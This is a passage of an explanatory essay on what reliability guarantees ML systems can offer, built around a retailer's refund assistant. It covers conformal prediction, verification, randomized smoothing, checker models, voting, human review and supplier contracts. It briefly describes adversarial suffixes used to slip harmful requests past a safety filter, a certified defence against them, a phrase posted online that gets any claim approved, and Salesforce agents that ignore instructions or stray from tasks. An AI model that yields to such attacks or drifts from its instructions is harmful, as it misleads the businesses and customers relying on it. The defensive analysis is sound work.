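Suppose 80% of requests are easy and the lists contain the right reason for 97.5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and the lists cover only 60%. Overall coverage is

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

The retailer then changes its courier, and hard requests become half of the total:

0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 60% ≈ 79%

The model and the threshold have not changed, but the guarantee has failed because the new requests are not exchangeable with the old ones. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) calls the conformal guarantee "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". It holds for any mix of requests, provided the mix stays the same.

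If the retailer can tell in advance which requests are hard, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each group. Both groups then get 90% coverage, even if their proportions change. The lists for hard requests will be longer. The retailer also needs enough examples of each group. Since hard requests make up 20% of the total, it would have to sort through about 500 past requests to find 99 hard ones.

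The retailer could instead reweight the calibration requests, as a developer can reweight training data after a covariate shift. It would count each hard request 2.5 times and each easy one 0.625 times, then compute the threshold from the weighted scores. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the right answer to each request hasn't changed. But the result is less precise, because 80 easy and 20 hard requests weighted this way are about as informative as 64 unweighted ones.

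When the mix drifts in a way nobody can describe, the retailer can give more weight to recent requests. Angelopoulos and Bates present a theorem that limits the loss of coverage:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × (weighted sum of ε_i)

Here ε_i is the distance between the distribution that produced old request i and the one that will produce the next request. It is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the courier example, ε is 0.3 for every old request, because the share of hard requests rose from 20% to 50%. With 99 equally weighted requests, the theorem guarantees only about 31% coverage, although actual coverage is 79%. Angelopoulos and Bates applied a moving window to temperature forecasts, and coverage recovered quickly after an abrupt change in the data. They could not state a formal bound, because they could not measure the distances.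 A retailer facing an unknown drift wouldn't know ε either.

### A guarantee for each customer

A customer whose request is hard may not care that the lists are right for 90% of customers overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25. Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

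Earlier proofs, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that such a guarantee is useless without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method predicts a number, such as the right refund in pounds, and promises 90% coverage at almost every possible input, whatever the distribution. Past data can't rule out a sudden jump in the right answer at the new customer's exact input, so the method's intervals must have infinite expected length, except at inputs that recur exactly. A full order record with its text, times and amounts hardly ever recurs, so nearly every refund request has this problem.

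Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker promise, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of customers. A crude way to keep it is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of all customers then get a wrong interval, and even if they all belong to one group of 10%, that group still has 95% coverage. This makes the intervals much wider, and the researchers prove that no method can do much better. The promise is hard to keep because it covers every such group, including groups that nobody would think of and that happen to contain all the errors. A supplier can offer useful guarantees for a limited set of groups, such as each country or product type, if it names them beforehand and has enough data on each.

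### Conformal methods for language models

A language model answering a multiple-choice question can use the procedure unchanged, because there are only a few possible answers to score. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on the general-knowledge questions in MMLU and found that standard conformal prediction often falls short of its target coverage when the new questions come from a different domain. Their version gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new prompt, and its coverage was more reliable, especially under large shifts. It needs a measure of similarity that reflects how the questions have changed, and there may be no similar calibration questions for an entirely new kind of question.

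Written answers need a different approach, because a list of every acceptable paragraph would be endless. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, break an answer into separate claims, give each a confidence score and delete those below a threshold. They set the threshold using answers that people have already checked, so that the remaining claims are all correct in a chosen share of answers. On factual questions and mathematics, they could guarantee this for 80% to 90% of answers while keeping most of the original text.

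*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) continues this line of work and includes tests on long answers by the model Mistral 7B with a target of 80%. At that target, one answer in five may still contain a false claim. A supplier can raise the target, but the method then deletes more of the answer. An empty answer meets any target because it contains no false claims. For the refund assistant, this kind of guarantee would suit explanations of the returns policy better than the decision itself, because no part of the decision can be left out.

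The threshold is also specific to the model that produced the calibration scores. If the supplier switches to a new or compressed version, the old scores may not match the new ones even when the requests are unchanged. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) addresses this kind of change. The simplest remedy is to rescore the calibration requests with the new version, but the retailer can do this only if it has kept the requests and knows that the model has changed.

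### Proofs about a network

Formal verification aims to prove that a system has some property for every input in a stated set. A neural network is a long formula, mostly additions and multiplications plus simple functions such as max(0, z), so a program can work out which outputs are possible for a range of inputs.

For example, suppose a tiny network takes a damage estimate d between 0.6 and 0.8 as its input. It computes h = max(0, 2d − 0.5) and then a final score of 3h − 1.5, and it approves the claim if the score is above zero. Over the whole range of d, 2d − 0.5 lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and so does h. The final score therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.8, which proves that the network approves every claim in the range, including those with values of d that nobody has tried.

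In a larger network, this method soon overestimates the range of possible outputs. Suppose two units both compute d and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, but the calculation treats the units as if they varied separately and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such overestimates can grow until the range is too wide to prove anything. An exact method considers two cases for each max(0, z), one where z is positive and one where it isn't. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification tools rule out most of them without examining each one, but the worst case remains intractable.

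In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks of that size. They studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 units, about 13,000 weights and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. For example, they proved that most of these networks gave the advisory "clear of conflict" a score within a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower.

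Later tools can verify much larger networks if the set of inputs is small. An annual competition for verification tools has included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The questions concerned slight changes to particular pictures. Such changes leave most of the network's units in the same state, so there are fewer cases to check. The size of the input set therefore matters as much as the number of weights. A supplier could truthfully advertise a verified model with 138 million weights even if the proof covers only a few pictures and slight variations of them.

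Proofs about how often a language model is right remain far from practical use. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers whose only task was to return the largest of a few numbers. The proofs depended on a detailed understanding of how the models did this. Commercial language models have billions of weights or more, and nobody has published a comparable proof for one of them.

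### Randomized smoothing

A developer can avoid analysing the network by changing how the system uses it. In randomized smoothing, the system adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change if somebody alters the input by less than

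R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the model's most common answer on noisy copies of the input, and p_B is the probability of its second most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the input's numbers.

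Suppose σ is 0.5, the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "damaged", and the other 10% get "undamaged". Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The result holds because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, a change of size r reduces the probability of "damaged" to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). For r = 0.5 this is 61%, so "damaged" is still the majority label. The probability falls to 50% at r = 0.64.

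The system has to estimate these probabilities from samples, so the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the rule of three puts p_A above 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 1.37. The network has to run 1,000 times to certify one answer.

A radius of 0.64 is small for an ordinary picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. If the change were spread evenly, each number could move by only 0.0017, less than half of one of the 255 steps in a standard image file. Moving the camera slightly to one side changes the picture by far more than that. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right and certified within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of pictures. The certificate also covers only the stated kind of change. Zhao points out that a robustness guarantee may rest on a model of attacks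 that natural shifts do not follow.

Developers can't add this kind of noise to words, but similar arguments exist for text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) considers an attacker who adds up to a fixed number of tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The paper's system removes tokens from the end one at a time and runs the filter on each shortened version. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter catches the original, the system also catches the attacked version. This holds for a filter of any size, but only if the attacker adds text just at the end.

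### Why "the right refund" is hard to specify

To verify that the assistant pays the right refund, someone would first have to define the right refund for every possible request. Some rules are easy to formalise: the refund must not exceed the purchase price, and the date must fall within the return window. But the retailer's policy may also promise a refund if the goods were "not as described", or if the customer took "reasonable care". A formal definition would have to specify which photographs and sentences meet those conditions. If the retailer could write a program to do that, it could use the program instead of the model.

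The retailer could instead use its experienced staff's decisions as the definition. That works for a test, because staff can judge 300 requests, but a proof would need their judgement on every possible request, including those on which staff would disagree.

Even a complete definition would apply only to the information the assistant receives. If the courier's record shows a delivery but a neighbour took the parcel, the assistant could follow the verified rule exactly and still refuse a customer who never got her kettle. Proofs are therefore most useful for partial properties that concern the records themselves, such as the cap on payments.

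### What no method can guarantee

Some guarantees are impossible however much data the supplier has. Suppose the retailer starts selling theatre tickets, which soon account for 8% of requests but don't appear in the old records. The policy might allow refunds on all tickets or on none. The old records would be the same either way, so an assistant that has learned only from them must treat tickets the same way under both policies. If it approves every ticket refund, it makes no errors on tickets under the first policy but is wrong on 8% of all requests under the second. If it approves half, it is wrong on 4% of all requests under either policy. No method based only on the old records can guarantee an error rate below 4% under both policies.

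Zhao gives the general form of this argument. If some region of inputs has zero probability in training and positive probability in use, and nothing constrains the right answers there, no learner can guarantee low error from the training data alone. Better algorithms and larger models don't help, because the training data doesn't include the retailer's decision about tickets.

A guarantee becomes possible again if the old and new cases are related in some known way. For a choice between two answers, such as approving or refusing, Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that Zhao presents as

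new error ≤ old error + ½ × d + λ*

The discrepancy d measures how much the disagreement between two models of the chosen type can change from the old mix of inputs to the new one. The term λ* is the smallest total of old and new error that any single model of that type can achieve. If old error is 5%, ½ × d is 4% and λ* is 3%, the error on new cases is at most 12%.

The supplier can estimate d from new requests before anyone has decided them, but λ* depends on the correct decisions. With the shorter return window, the requests themselves can stay the same, which makes d zero. But if 10% of them arrive between day 14 and day 30, every rule gets each of those requests wrong under either the old policy or the new one, so λ* is at least 10%.

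Researchers have also studied methods that may decline to give a guarantee. Such a method receives labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, and either returns a model with a guaranteed low error or rejects the new cases as too different. Like the other results, this guarantee depends on assumptions about the right answers, but the supplier doesn't have to assume in advance that every shift is harmless.

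### The population or set behind a guarantee

A supplier can write each of these guarantees in the form "for inputs from D, the system has property G." In a clean test, D is the population of requests the auditors sampled from, and G is a limit on how often the system fails. In conformal prediction, D is the population that produced both the calibration requests and the new ones, and G is the average coverage of the lists. In a proof, D is a defined set, and G holds for every member of it. If the proof uses randomized smoothing, G instead holds with high confidence for each certified input.

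A guarantee about a set of requests is easier to enforce than one about a population, because ordinary code can check whether each request is in the set. If a proof covers orders in pounds worth less than £500, the code can send every other order to staff. No program can check whether a single request belongs to last year's population, since the same words could have come from this year or last. The retailer can only compare many requests at once. If hard requests rose from 20% to 50%, it would see the change clearly within a few hundred requests, but the assistant would already have decided them.

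## How can a dependable product be built on an unreliable model?

Ordinary code can inspect a request before the model receives it and check a decision before it takes effect. People can do both, but more slowly. A supplier can therefore make promises about the refund assistant that it could not make about the model alone.

Machine Learning in Production borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Raising a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls, because errors become rarer but each one does as much harm as before. The textbook advises developers to assume the model will sometimes be wrong and to design the rest of the system accordingly.

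### Fixed rules

A refund ceiling works like the valve. The assistant proposes a payment, and a separate program sends the money only if the amount is no more than the purchase price. The ceiling holds no matter what a customer types, because the program never reads the customer's message. But it covers only payments that go through that program. If the assistant could also issue vouchers, a customer's message might get it to issue one for £10,000.

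A limit on each payment still lets the assistant refund the same kettle twice, so the program has to add up all refunds for an order. Even then, losses across many orders could be large. Suppose the retailer normally refunds £10,000 a day, and somebody posts a phrase online that gets any claim approved. A daily limit of £12,000 would contain the damage until staff investigated, but it would also delay honest customers' refunds in the busy week after Christmas. Limits on payments also don't stop the assistant from wrongly refusing refunds.

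Fixed rules are repeatable but can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes this limit in its own rules on agents' use of tools. For example, if the order record contains the wrong price, the ceiling will be wrong too.

Writing enough rules also takes a lot of work. In an experiment with medical agents, Hong and colleagues wrote enforceable code for only 23 of the 88 rules in their policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) builds on that experiment by using language models to translate more of the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. Software can then detect rules that conflict or have no effect, but it can't confirm that a translated rule means what the policy's writers intended.

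### Valid form, false content

A developer can also restrict what the model can write. At each step, the software excludes every token that would break a required format, and the model chooses from the rest. The refund assistant's output could then contain only "approve" or "refuse", an amount in pounds and a reason from a fixed list. Unless the output hits a length limit, the next program can always read it. This prevents failures like the one in 2023, when GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code.

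Restricting the output format does not make the decision right, since "Approve, £40.00" and "refuse, £0.00" both fit the format. A required field can even lead the model to make up a value, because it has to put something there.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for structured answers to legal questions, including the law that supported each answer. They requested the structure in the prompt but did not enforce it token by token. In a sample they checked in more detail, only about half of the cited laws were correct. The others were the wrong law or did not exist. No model scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for agreement with experts' written answers. The score also falls when an answer leaves something out, so 0.45 doesn't mean that more than half of the statements were false.

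A better format would let the model enter "not found". Ordinary code could also look up each citation and reject any to a law that doesn't exist, though it would still accept a real law that is irrelevant to the question.

### Checking with tests and proofs

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. If a model writes a program, for example, the developer can run it on inputs with known results. But a program that passes can still fail on other inputs.

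A proof checker is stricter. Lean, a language for writing mathematics formally, has a small core program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. *Position* (2026) cites a system by Xin and colleagues that solved 95.08% of the competition problems in the miniF2F collection, with Lean certifying each accepted step. The model could propose many bad proofs without harm, because Lean would reject them. On the remaining 5% of problems, the failure was visible because the system produced no accepted proof.

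The same arrangement works for proofs about software. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), an agent proposes proof steps and a conventional verifier checks each one. The paper avoids calling the whole process formal verification because the agent first has to translate the program and the developer's intentions into the verifier's language, and nobody has proved all of those translations correct.

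AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that checks a model's answers against written policies, such as a retailer's returns policy. It describes the service in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* A language model first turns the policy into logical rules and variables, such as the number of days since delivery, and the retailer reviews them. When the retailer's assistant answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into values for those variables. A logic program then checks whether the answer follows from the rules or contradicts them.

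The deduction is sound, but it applies only to what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might mark this claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. The service reports problems but doesn't block the answer, so the retailer's own software has to act on them. Each check adds a delay and a charge.

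When AWS launched the tool, it claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 explanations and 950 are right. A checker that recognises 99% of the right ones passes about 940 of them, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the 50 wrong ones also pass. A checker that approved everything would score 100%. AWS noted in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

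Independent tests of the AWS service are hard to find, but researchers have tested comparable promises about legal software. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research look up documents before answering, and vendors marketed them as "hallucination-free". According to a study that Manrique and colleagues cite, such tools still answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied the translation step in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. Several of them work at AWS, though they did not test its commercial service. Suppose a policy gives free returns on orders over £50, but the translation changes "over" to "under". Both rules are logically consistent, so a program that checks only for consistency gives them the same verdict. Among 950 translations by language models, 260 (27%) received the same verdict as a reference translation but had a different logical meaning.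 The researchers had selected these translations for a benchmark, so 27% is not an error rate for any product.

They then trained a language model to detect such mistakes. It scored 0.96 at distinguishing faithful from unfaithful translations, compared with 0.86 for checking whether five translations agreed. The improvement is useful, but the guarantee now depends on another learned model.

### A second model as checker

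A second language model can check almost anything, including explanations that can't be expressed in formal logic, but it can also be wrong. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five specialised guard models on applying a written policy, and found them "far from reliable", especially when one rule depended on another. Returns policies often contain such rules, for example that sale items can be returned only if they are faulty.

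Faster checkers tend to be more brittle. In *LPG* (2026), reordering the policy's rules changed accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points for guard models that answer immediately. Guard models that reasoned first were more accurate but took over ten times as long.

The checker may also share the first model's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, graded models' answers to multiple-choice questions against the answers of another model. The grading model counted a wrong answer as right whenever both had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company. It also marked stronger models' correct answers as wrong when its own answer was incorrect. To find out how many errors a checker catches, a retailer has to test it on decisions that people have already judged.

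### Errors over many steps

Checking is most valuable when an agent must complete a long series of steps. Suppose a refund takes 20 steps, from reading the message to updating the stock record, and each succeeds 99% of the time. If one failure ruins the result and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If checking gets nine in ten errors fixed, the failure rate per step falls to 0.1% and the task succeeds 98% of the time. If it gets only half of them fixed, the task succeeds 90% of the time.

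Repeated checking also causes more false alarms. If the checker wrongly stops 2% of good steps, about a third of refunds will be interrupted unnecessarily at least once.

Another way to reduce errors is to give the model fewer steps. If ordinary code can do 13 of the 20 steps without error, the model has to get only seven right, and the refund succeeds 93% of the time without any checker. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz did something similar with his own agent. In *Is AI Doing Less & Less?* (2026), he recounts that he began by giving every task to a language model, which acted confidently but not always accurately. Six months later, 65% of the steps in his 14 workflows ran as ordinary code. Some workflows no longer used a model, while others still relied on one throughout. This is one person's experience, but his workflows were in real use.

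Salesforce, which sells customer relations software, has moved its agent product, Agentforce, in the same direction. The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers the product sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, one executive blamed the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also strayed from their tasks when users asked distracting questions.

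Salesforce denies that it has lost confidence in language models. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan quotes Madhav Thattai, a senior Salesforce executive, as saying that "90% consistency is not okay" in industries like finance and healthcare. The company's Agent Script feature therefore uses a language model for the conversation and fixed logic for steps that must happen in a set order. These statements show what Salesforce found it could sell to large companies, but not how many errors the change prevented.

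Fixed steps also prevent an agent from finding a better solution. Salesforce gives the example of a logistics agent that discovers it can shorten delivery times by sending goods through a less obvious distribution hub. At the retailer, a customer whose kettle came with a foreign plug might be happy with a £3 adapter, but a fixed process that allows only a refund or a refusal would rule that out.

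### Voting

A developer can also ask several models and take the majority decision. Suppose three models each make the wrong decision on 10% of requests. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong together with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the retailer has paid for three answers instead of one. If half of each model's errors are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the vote is wrong 5.8% of the time.

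Research suggests that real models share a large part of their errors. Kim and colleagues examined how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this agreement, because two good models that both gave the true answer would both be marked wrong.

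Manrique and colleagues found even closer agreement in October 2026. On 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The researchers concluded that voting does not help.

That conclusion is too strong, because the vote did beat the average model, which was right on about 75% of questions. If the models' errors had been independent, however, a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. The researchers also point out that on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, and suggest that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, since at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

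Averaging numerical estimates runs into the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. If three forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them leaves this fraction of the error variance:

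r + (1 − r)/3

For the models, 85% of the variance remains. For people with a correlation of 0.2, 47% remains.

A refund decision has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong agree. The retailer needs to know how often both are wrong on the same request. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of the month's 10,000 requests, and staff decide whenever the models disagree. If the errors are independent, the models disagree on 950 requests and are both wrong on 25. If they are both wrong on 300, they disagree on only 400. Staff then have fewer requests to decide, but 12 times as many shared errors go through. A low rate of disagreement can therefore result from shared mistakes rather than accuracy.

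### Handing doubtful cases to people

The retailer could instead use a confidence score to choose which requests its staff decide. Suppose staff can take a tenth of the requests, or 1,000 a month, and decide them all correctly. If that tenth contains 80% of the errors, the monthly total falls from 500 errors to 100. If the score is no better than chance, that tenth contains only 50 errors, and 450 remain.

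At five minutes a case, the staff spend about 83 hours a month on this with either score. They spend 12.5 minutes for each error they prevent with the good score and 100 minutes with the useless one.

People also miss errors, particularly when they see the model's answer first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, at about 82% and 45%. Waymo's remote assistant, who told a car that a stopped school bus was not a school bus, made a different kind of error, since the car had asked an open question rather than suggesting an answer.

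If the retailer's staff correct only 70% of the errors they see, human review prevents fewer errors:

| How the retailer picks 1,000 requests | Errors among them | Errors left if staff correct all | Errors left if staff correct 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good confidence score | 400 | 100 | 220 |
| At random | 50 | 450 | 465 |

These figures also assume that staff never overturn a correct decision. The retailer could make the model's answer less influential by hiding it until the staff member has decided, but then staff can't save time by just confirming it.

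Machine Learning in Production suggests deliberately feeding wrong predictions into a live system, so that developers have to make sure the rest of the system can handle them. The retailer could test its reviewers the same way, by adding 50 requests with known wrong decisions to their queue. If they corrected 35, their estimated correction rate would be 70%, give or take about 13 points.

A company that removes human review saves the time it takes, but reviewers can no longer catch errors before they take effect. VentureBeat surveyed companies that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of them let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) interprets this as growing caution. A 19-point fall in one month may also partly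 reflect a different set of respondents.

The retailer can also give people time to undo a decision. If it holds each payment for a day, staff can cancel a suspicious batch before the money leaves, although honest customers also wait a day longer. An appeals process can reverse wrong refusals, but only for customers who complain.

### A restricted operating domain

Restricting which requests the assistant may decide can reduce errors without a confidence score. In the courier example, the assistant was right on 98% of routine returns but only 68% of damage claims. If the retailer restricts the assistant to routine returns, staff handle the 1,000 damage claims each month, and the assistant's monthly errors fall from 500 to 180.

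When the new courier raises damage claims to 30% of requests, the assistant makes only 140 errors, because it now handles 7,000 requests instead of 9,000. Without the restriction, it would have made 1,100. But the staff's work rises from 83 hours a month to 250. If they have time for only 1,000 claims a month, the backlog will grow by 2,000 a month, so the company will need more staff or customers will wait longer.

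The code also has to recognise a damage claim. If customers choose the reason for a return from a menu, this takes one line, but some will choose the wrong reason, and a fraudulent claimant will choose whichever one is likely to succeed. If a learned model sorts the requests instead, it can misjudge which ones fall inside the operating domain.

Even inside its operating domain, the assistant's accuracy can change, for example when the retailer rewrites its policy, so staff need to keep checking the decisions it makes alone. If they audit 300 routine returns a month, they should expect about six errors at the usual rate of 2%. An alarm set at 12 errors would go off by chance in about 2% of months and would have about a 95% chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 6%. The audit takes another 25 hours a month, and the assistant may have made hundreds of extra errors before the alarm goes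 off.

After an alarm, the retailer can leave requests undecided for a few days, because a late refund does little harm. But the alarm would also send all 7,000 routine returns to the staff, who would need about 580 hours a month to handle them. A retailer that dismissed most of its refund staff when it bought the assistant would no longer have a working fallback.

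## What do suppliers promise their customers, and who pays for failures?

A retailer can cap payments, audit decisions and keep staff in reserve, but it pays for these measures and for the errors that remain. It could try to pass some of that cost to the supplier or an insurer. The standard contracts of two leading model suppliers give it very few grounds for a claim.

### The standard terms

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as published in November 2026, business customers get the service and its outputs "as is". Anthropic doesn't warrant that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. It also disclaims the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, a promise implied by law in many sales that a product suits the buyer's intended use. Customers have to decide whether the outputs suit their business and where a person should review them, and they have to warn their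 own users to check factual statements before relying on them.

OpenAI goes slightly further: its services agreement of May 2025 warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. But 500 wrong refund decisions a month don't breach that warranty unless the documentation states an error rate for them. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that content will be accurate or "that defects will be corrected", so a retailer that wanted written confirmation that the foreign-currency fault was gone would need a special agreement.

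These disclaimers are common, so they are not an admission that AI is less reliable than other software. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same OpenAI wording from July 2026 and reports similar clauses on 292 of 352 platforms, including Netflix.

Both suppliers make firmer promises about matters they control. Anthropic promises to keep customers' content confidential and not to train models on it. OpenAI promises to follow its published security measures and to show customers an independent audit report once a year. If OpenAI materially weakens those measures, customers can end the contract, but only within five business days.

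Both companies will also defend customers against claims that the companies' services infringe intellectual property. Anthropic's cover includes outputs, but excludes claims that arise from the customer's inputs or from combining outputs with other companies' technology. A supplier chose its training data and can prepare one legal defence for all its customers, but the accuracy of a refund decision depends on a returns policy that the supplier may never have seen.

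Availability is also easier to promise than accuracy, because a supplier can measure it without knowing what customers ask. Anthropic's standard terms provide the service only "as available", but cloud companies sell firmer commitments. Microsoft has offered 99.9% uptime for OpenAI's models on its Azure platform, with credits against the bill if uptime falls short. That allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. The refund assistant could meet this target every month and still make 500 wrong decisions.

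Even for a valid claim, both suppliers generally limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The limit doesn't apply to the intellectual-property cover, and OpenAI also makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

Suppose the retailer pays its supplier five euro cents a request, or €6,000 a year, and each wrong decision costs it €20. If the errors cost the retailer €120,000 a year, it could recover at most 5% of that. OpenAI's customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim about an application they built. If a shopper sued OpenAI over a refused refund, the retailer might have to pay for OpenAI's defence.

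The terms on updates offer little protection against regressions. OpenAI promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they may then leave. An update that fixed 350 refund decisions a month and broke 150 others would improve the service on average, so it would be hard to call that a material reduction. Customers could delay such a change by pinning a model version, but not indefinitely.

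Large customers may negotiate better terms, though such contracts rarely become public. Customers get less protection when they use unfinished features. For example, OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude beta services even from the indemnity.

### Payment per resolved case

Some companies that sell complete products, rather than access to a model, charge only for successful work. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, began charging 99 cents per resolved conversation for its Fin agent in 2023. With this pricing, a business pays the supplier no fee when a customer's question goes to a human, so the supplier bears part of the cost if its agent is unhelpful.

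The contract has to define "resolved", and the supplier usually counts the resolved conversations. Intercom has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A customer who leaves may be satisfied, but may also have given up or phoned the shop instead.

This definition works badly for refunds because a shopper who receives money she isn't owed has no reason to complain. Suppose the assistant makes 250 wrong approvals and 250 wrong refusals a month, and 100 of the wrongly refused customers ask for a person. At €1 a resolution, the supplier loses €100 in fees on those cases but collects €400 for the other wrong decisions, while the retailer loses €10,000.

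Payment per resolution can also discourage suppliers from having their assistants pass doubtful cases to staff. A contract could correct this with a penalty for errors, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. If the supplier earned €1 for a right decision, paid €3 for a wrong one and got nothing for a case sent to staff, it would profit on average only from decisions with more than a 75% chance of being right.

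Somebody would still have to establish which decisions were wrong. The retailer and supplier could agree on an independent reviewer who checks a random sample, and adjust the bill accordingly. Neither company should do the review alone, because the retailer would earn money by calling right decisions wrong, and the supplier would earn money by calling wrong decisions right.

### The price of a promise

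A supplier could go further and promise to pay the retailer €20 for every wrong decision. At 500 errors a month, the expected compensation is €10,000, or €1 per request. A supplier that now charges five cents per request would have to charge about €1.05 to recover the cost. The retailer would then pay for its errors in advance. Random variation would change the monthly total by only about €440, so the retailer could budget for ordinary errors without a guarantee.

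The promise becomes more useful if the error rate changes. A shift that doubles the error rate also doubles the expected compensation, to €20,000. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* gives a similar example, in which a fraud detector's new cases differ from its test data and its users face twice the expected fraud claims.

A supplier with 100 customers like this retailer might hope that good and bad months average out. Suppose each customer has an independent 5% chance each month of a shift that doubles its errors. On average, five customers are affected each month and the supplier pays €50,000 in extra compensation. A reserve of €110,000 would cover this extra compensation in more than 99% of months.

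Now suppose all 100 customers use the same model, and there is a 5% chance each month that a faulty update doubles everyone's errors. The average extra cost is still €50,000, but the actual extra cost is zero in most months and €1 million, roughly nine times the reserve, about once every 20 months. Having more customers doesn't help the supplier here, because the possible loss grows as fast as its income.

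Real faults may fall between these extremes. In 2025, for instance, misrouted requests in Anthropic's systems affected some platforms and customers much more than others. A change in the world can also make many decisions wrong at once, even if the system hasn't been updated. The podcast Data Science Conversations mentions house-valuation systems that lost over $300 million because they didn't adjust when prices fell.

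Compensation changes the incentives of the supplier and the retailer, but not the assistant's behaviour. If the supplier halved the error rate, it would save €5,000 a month on this customer alone. The retailer, however, has less reason to prevent errors that the supplier pays for, a problem insurers call moral hazard.

### Insured performance

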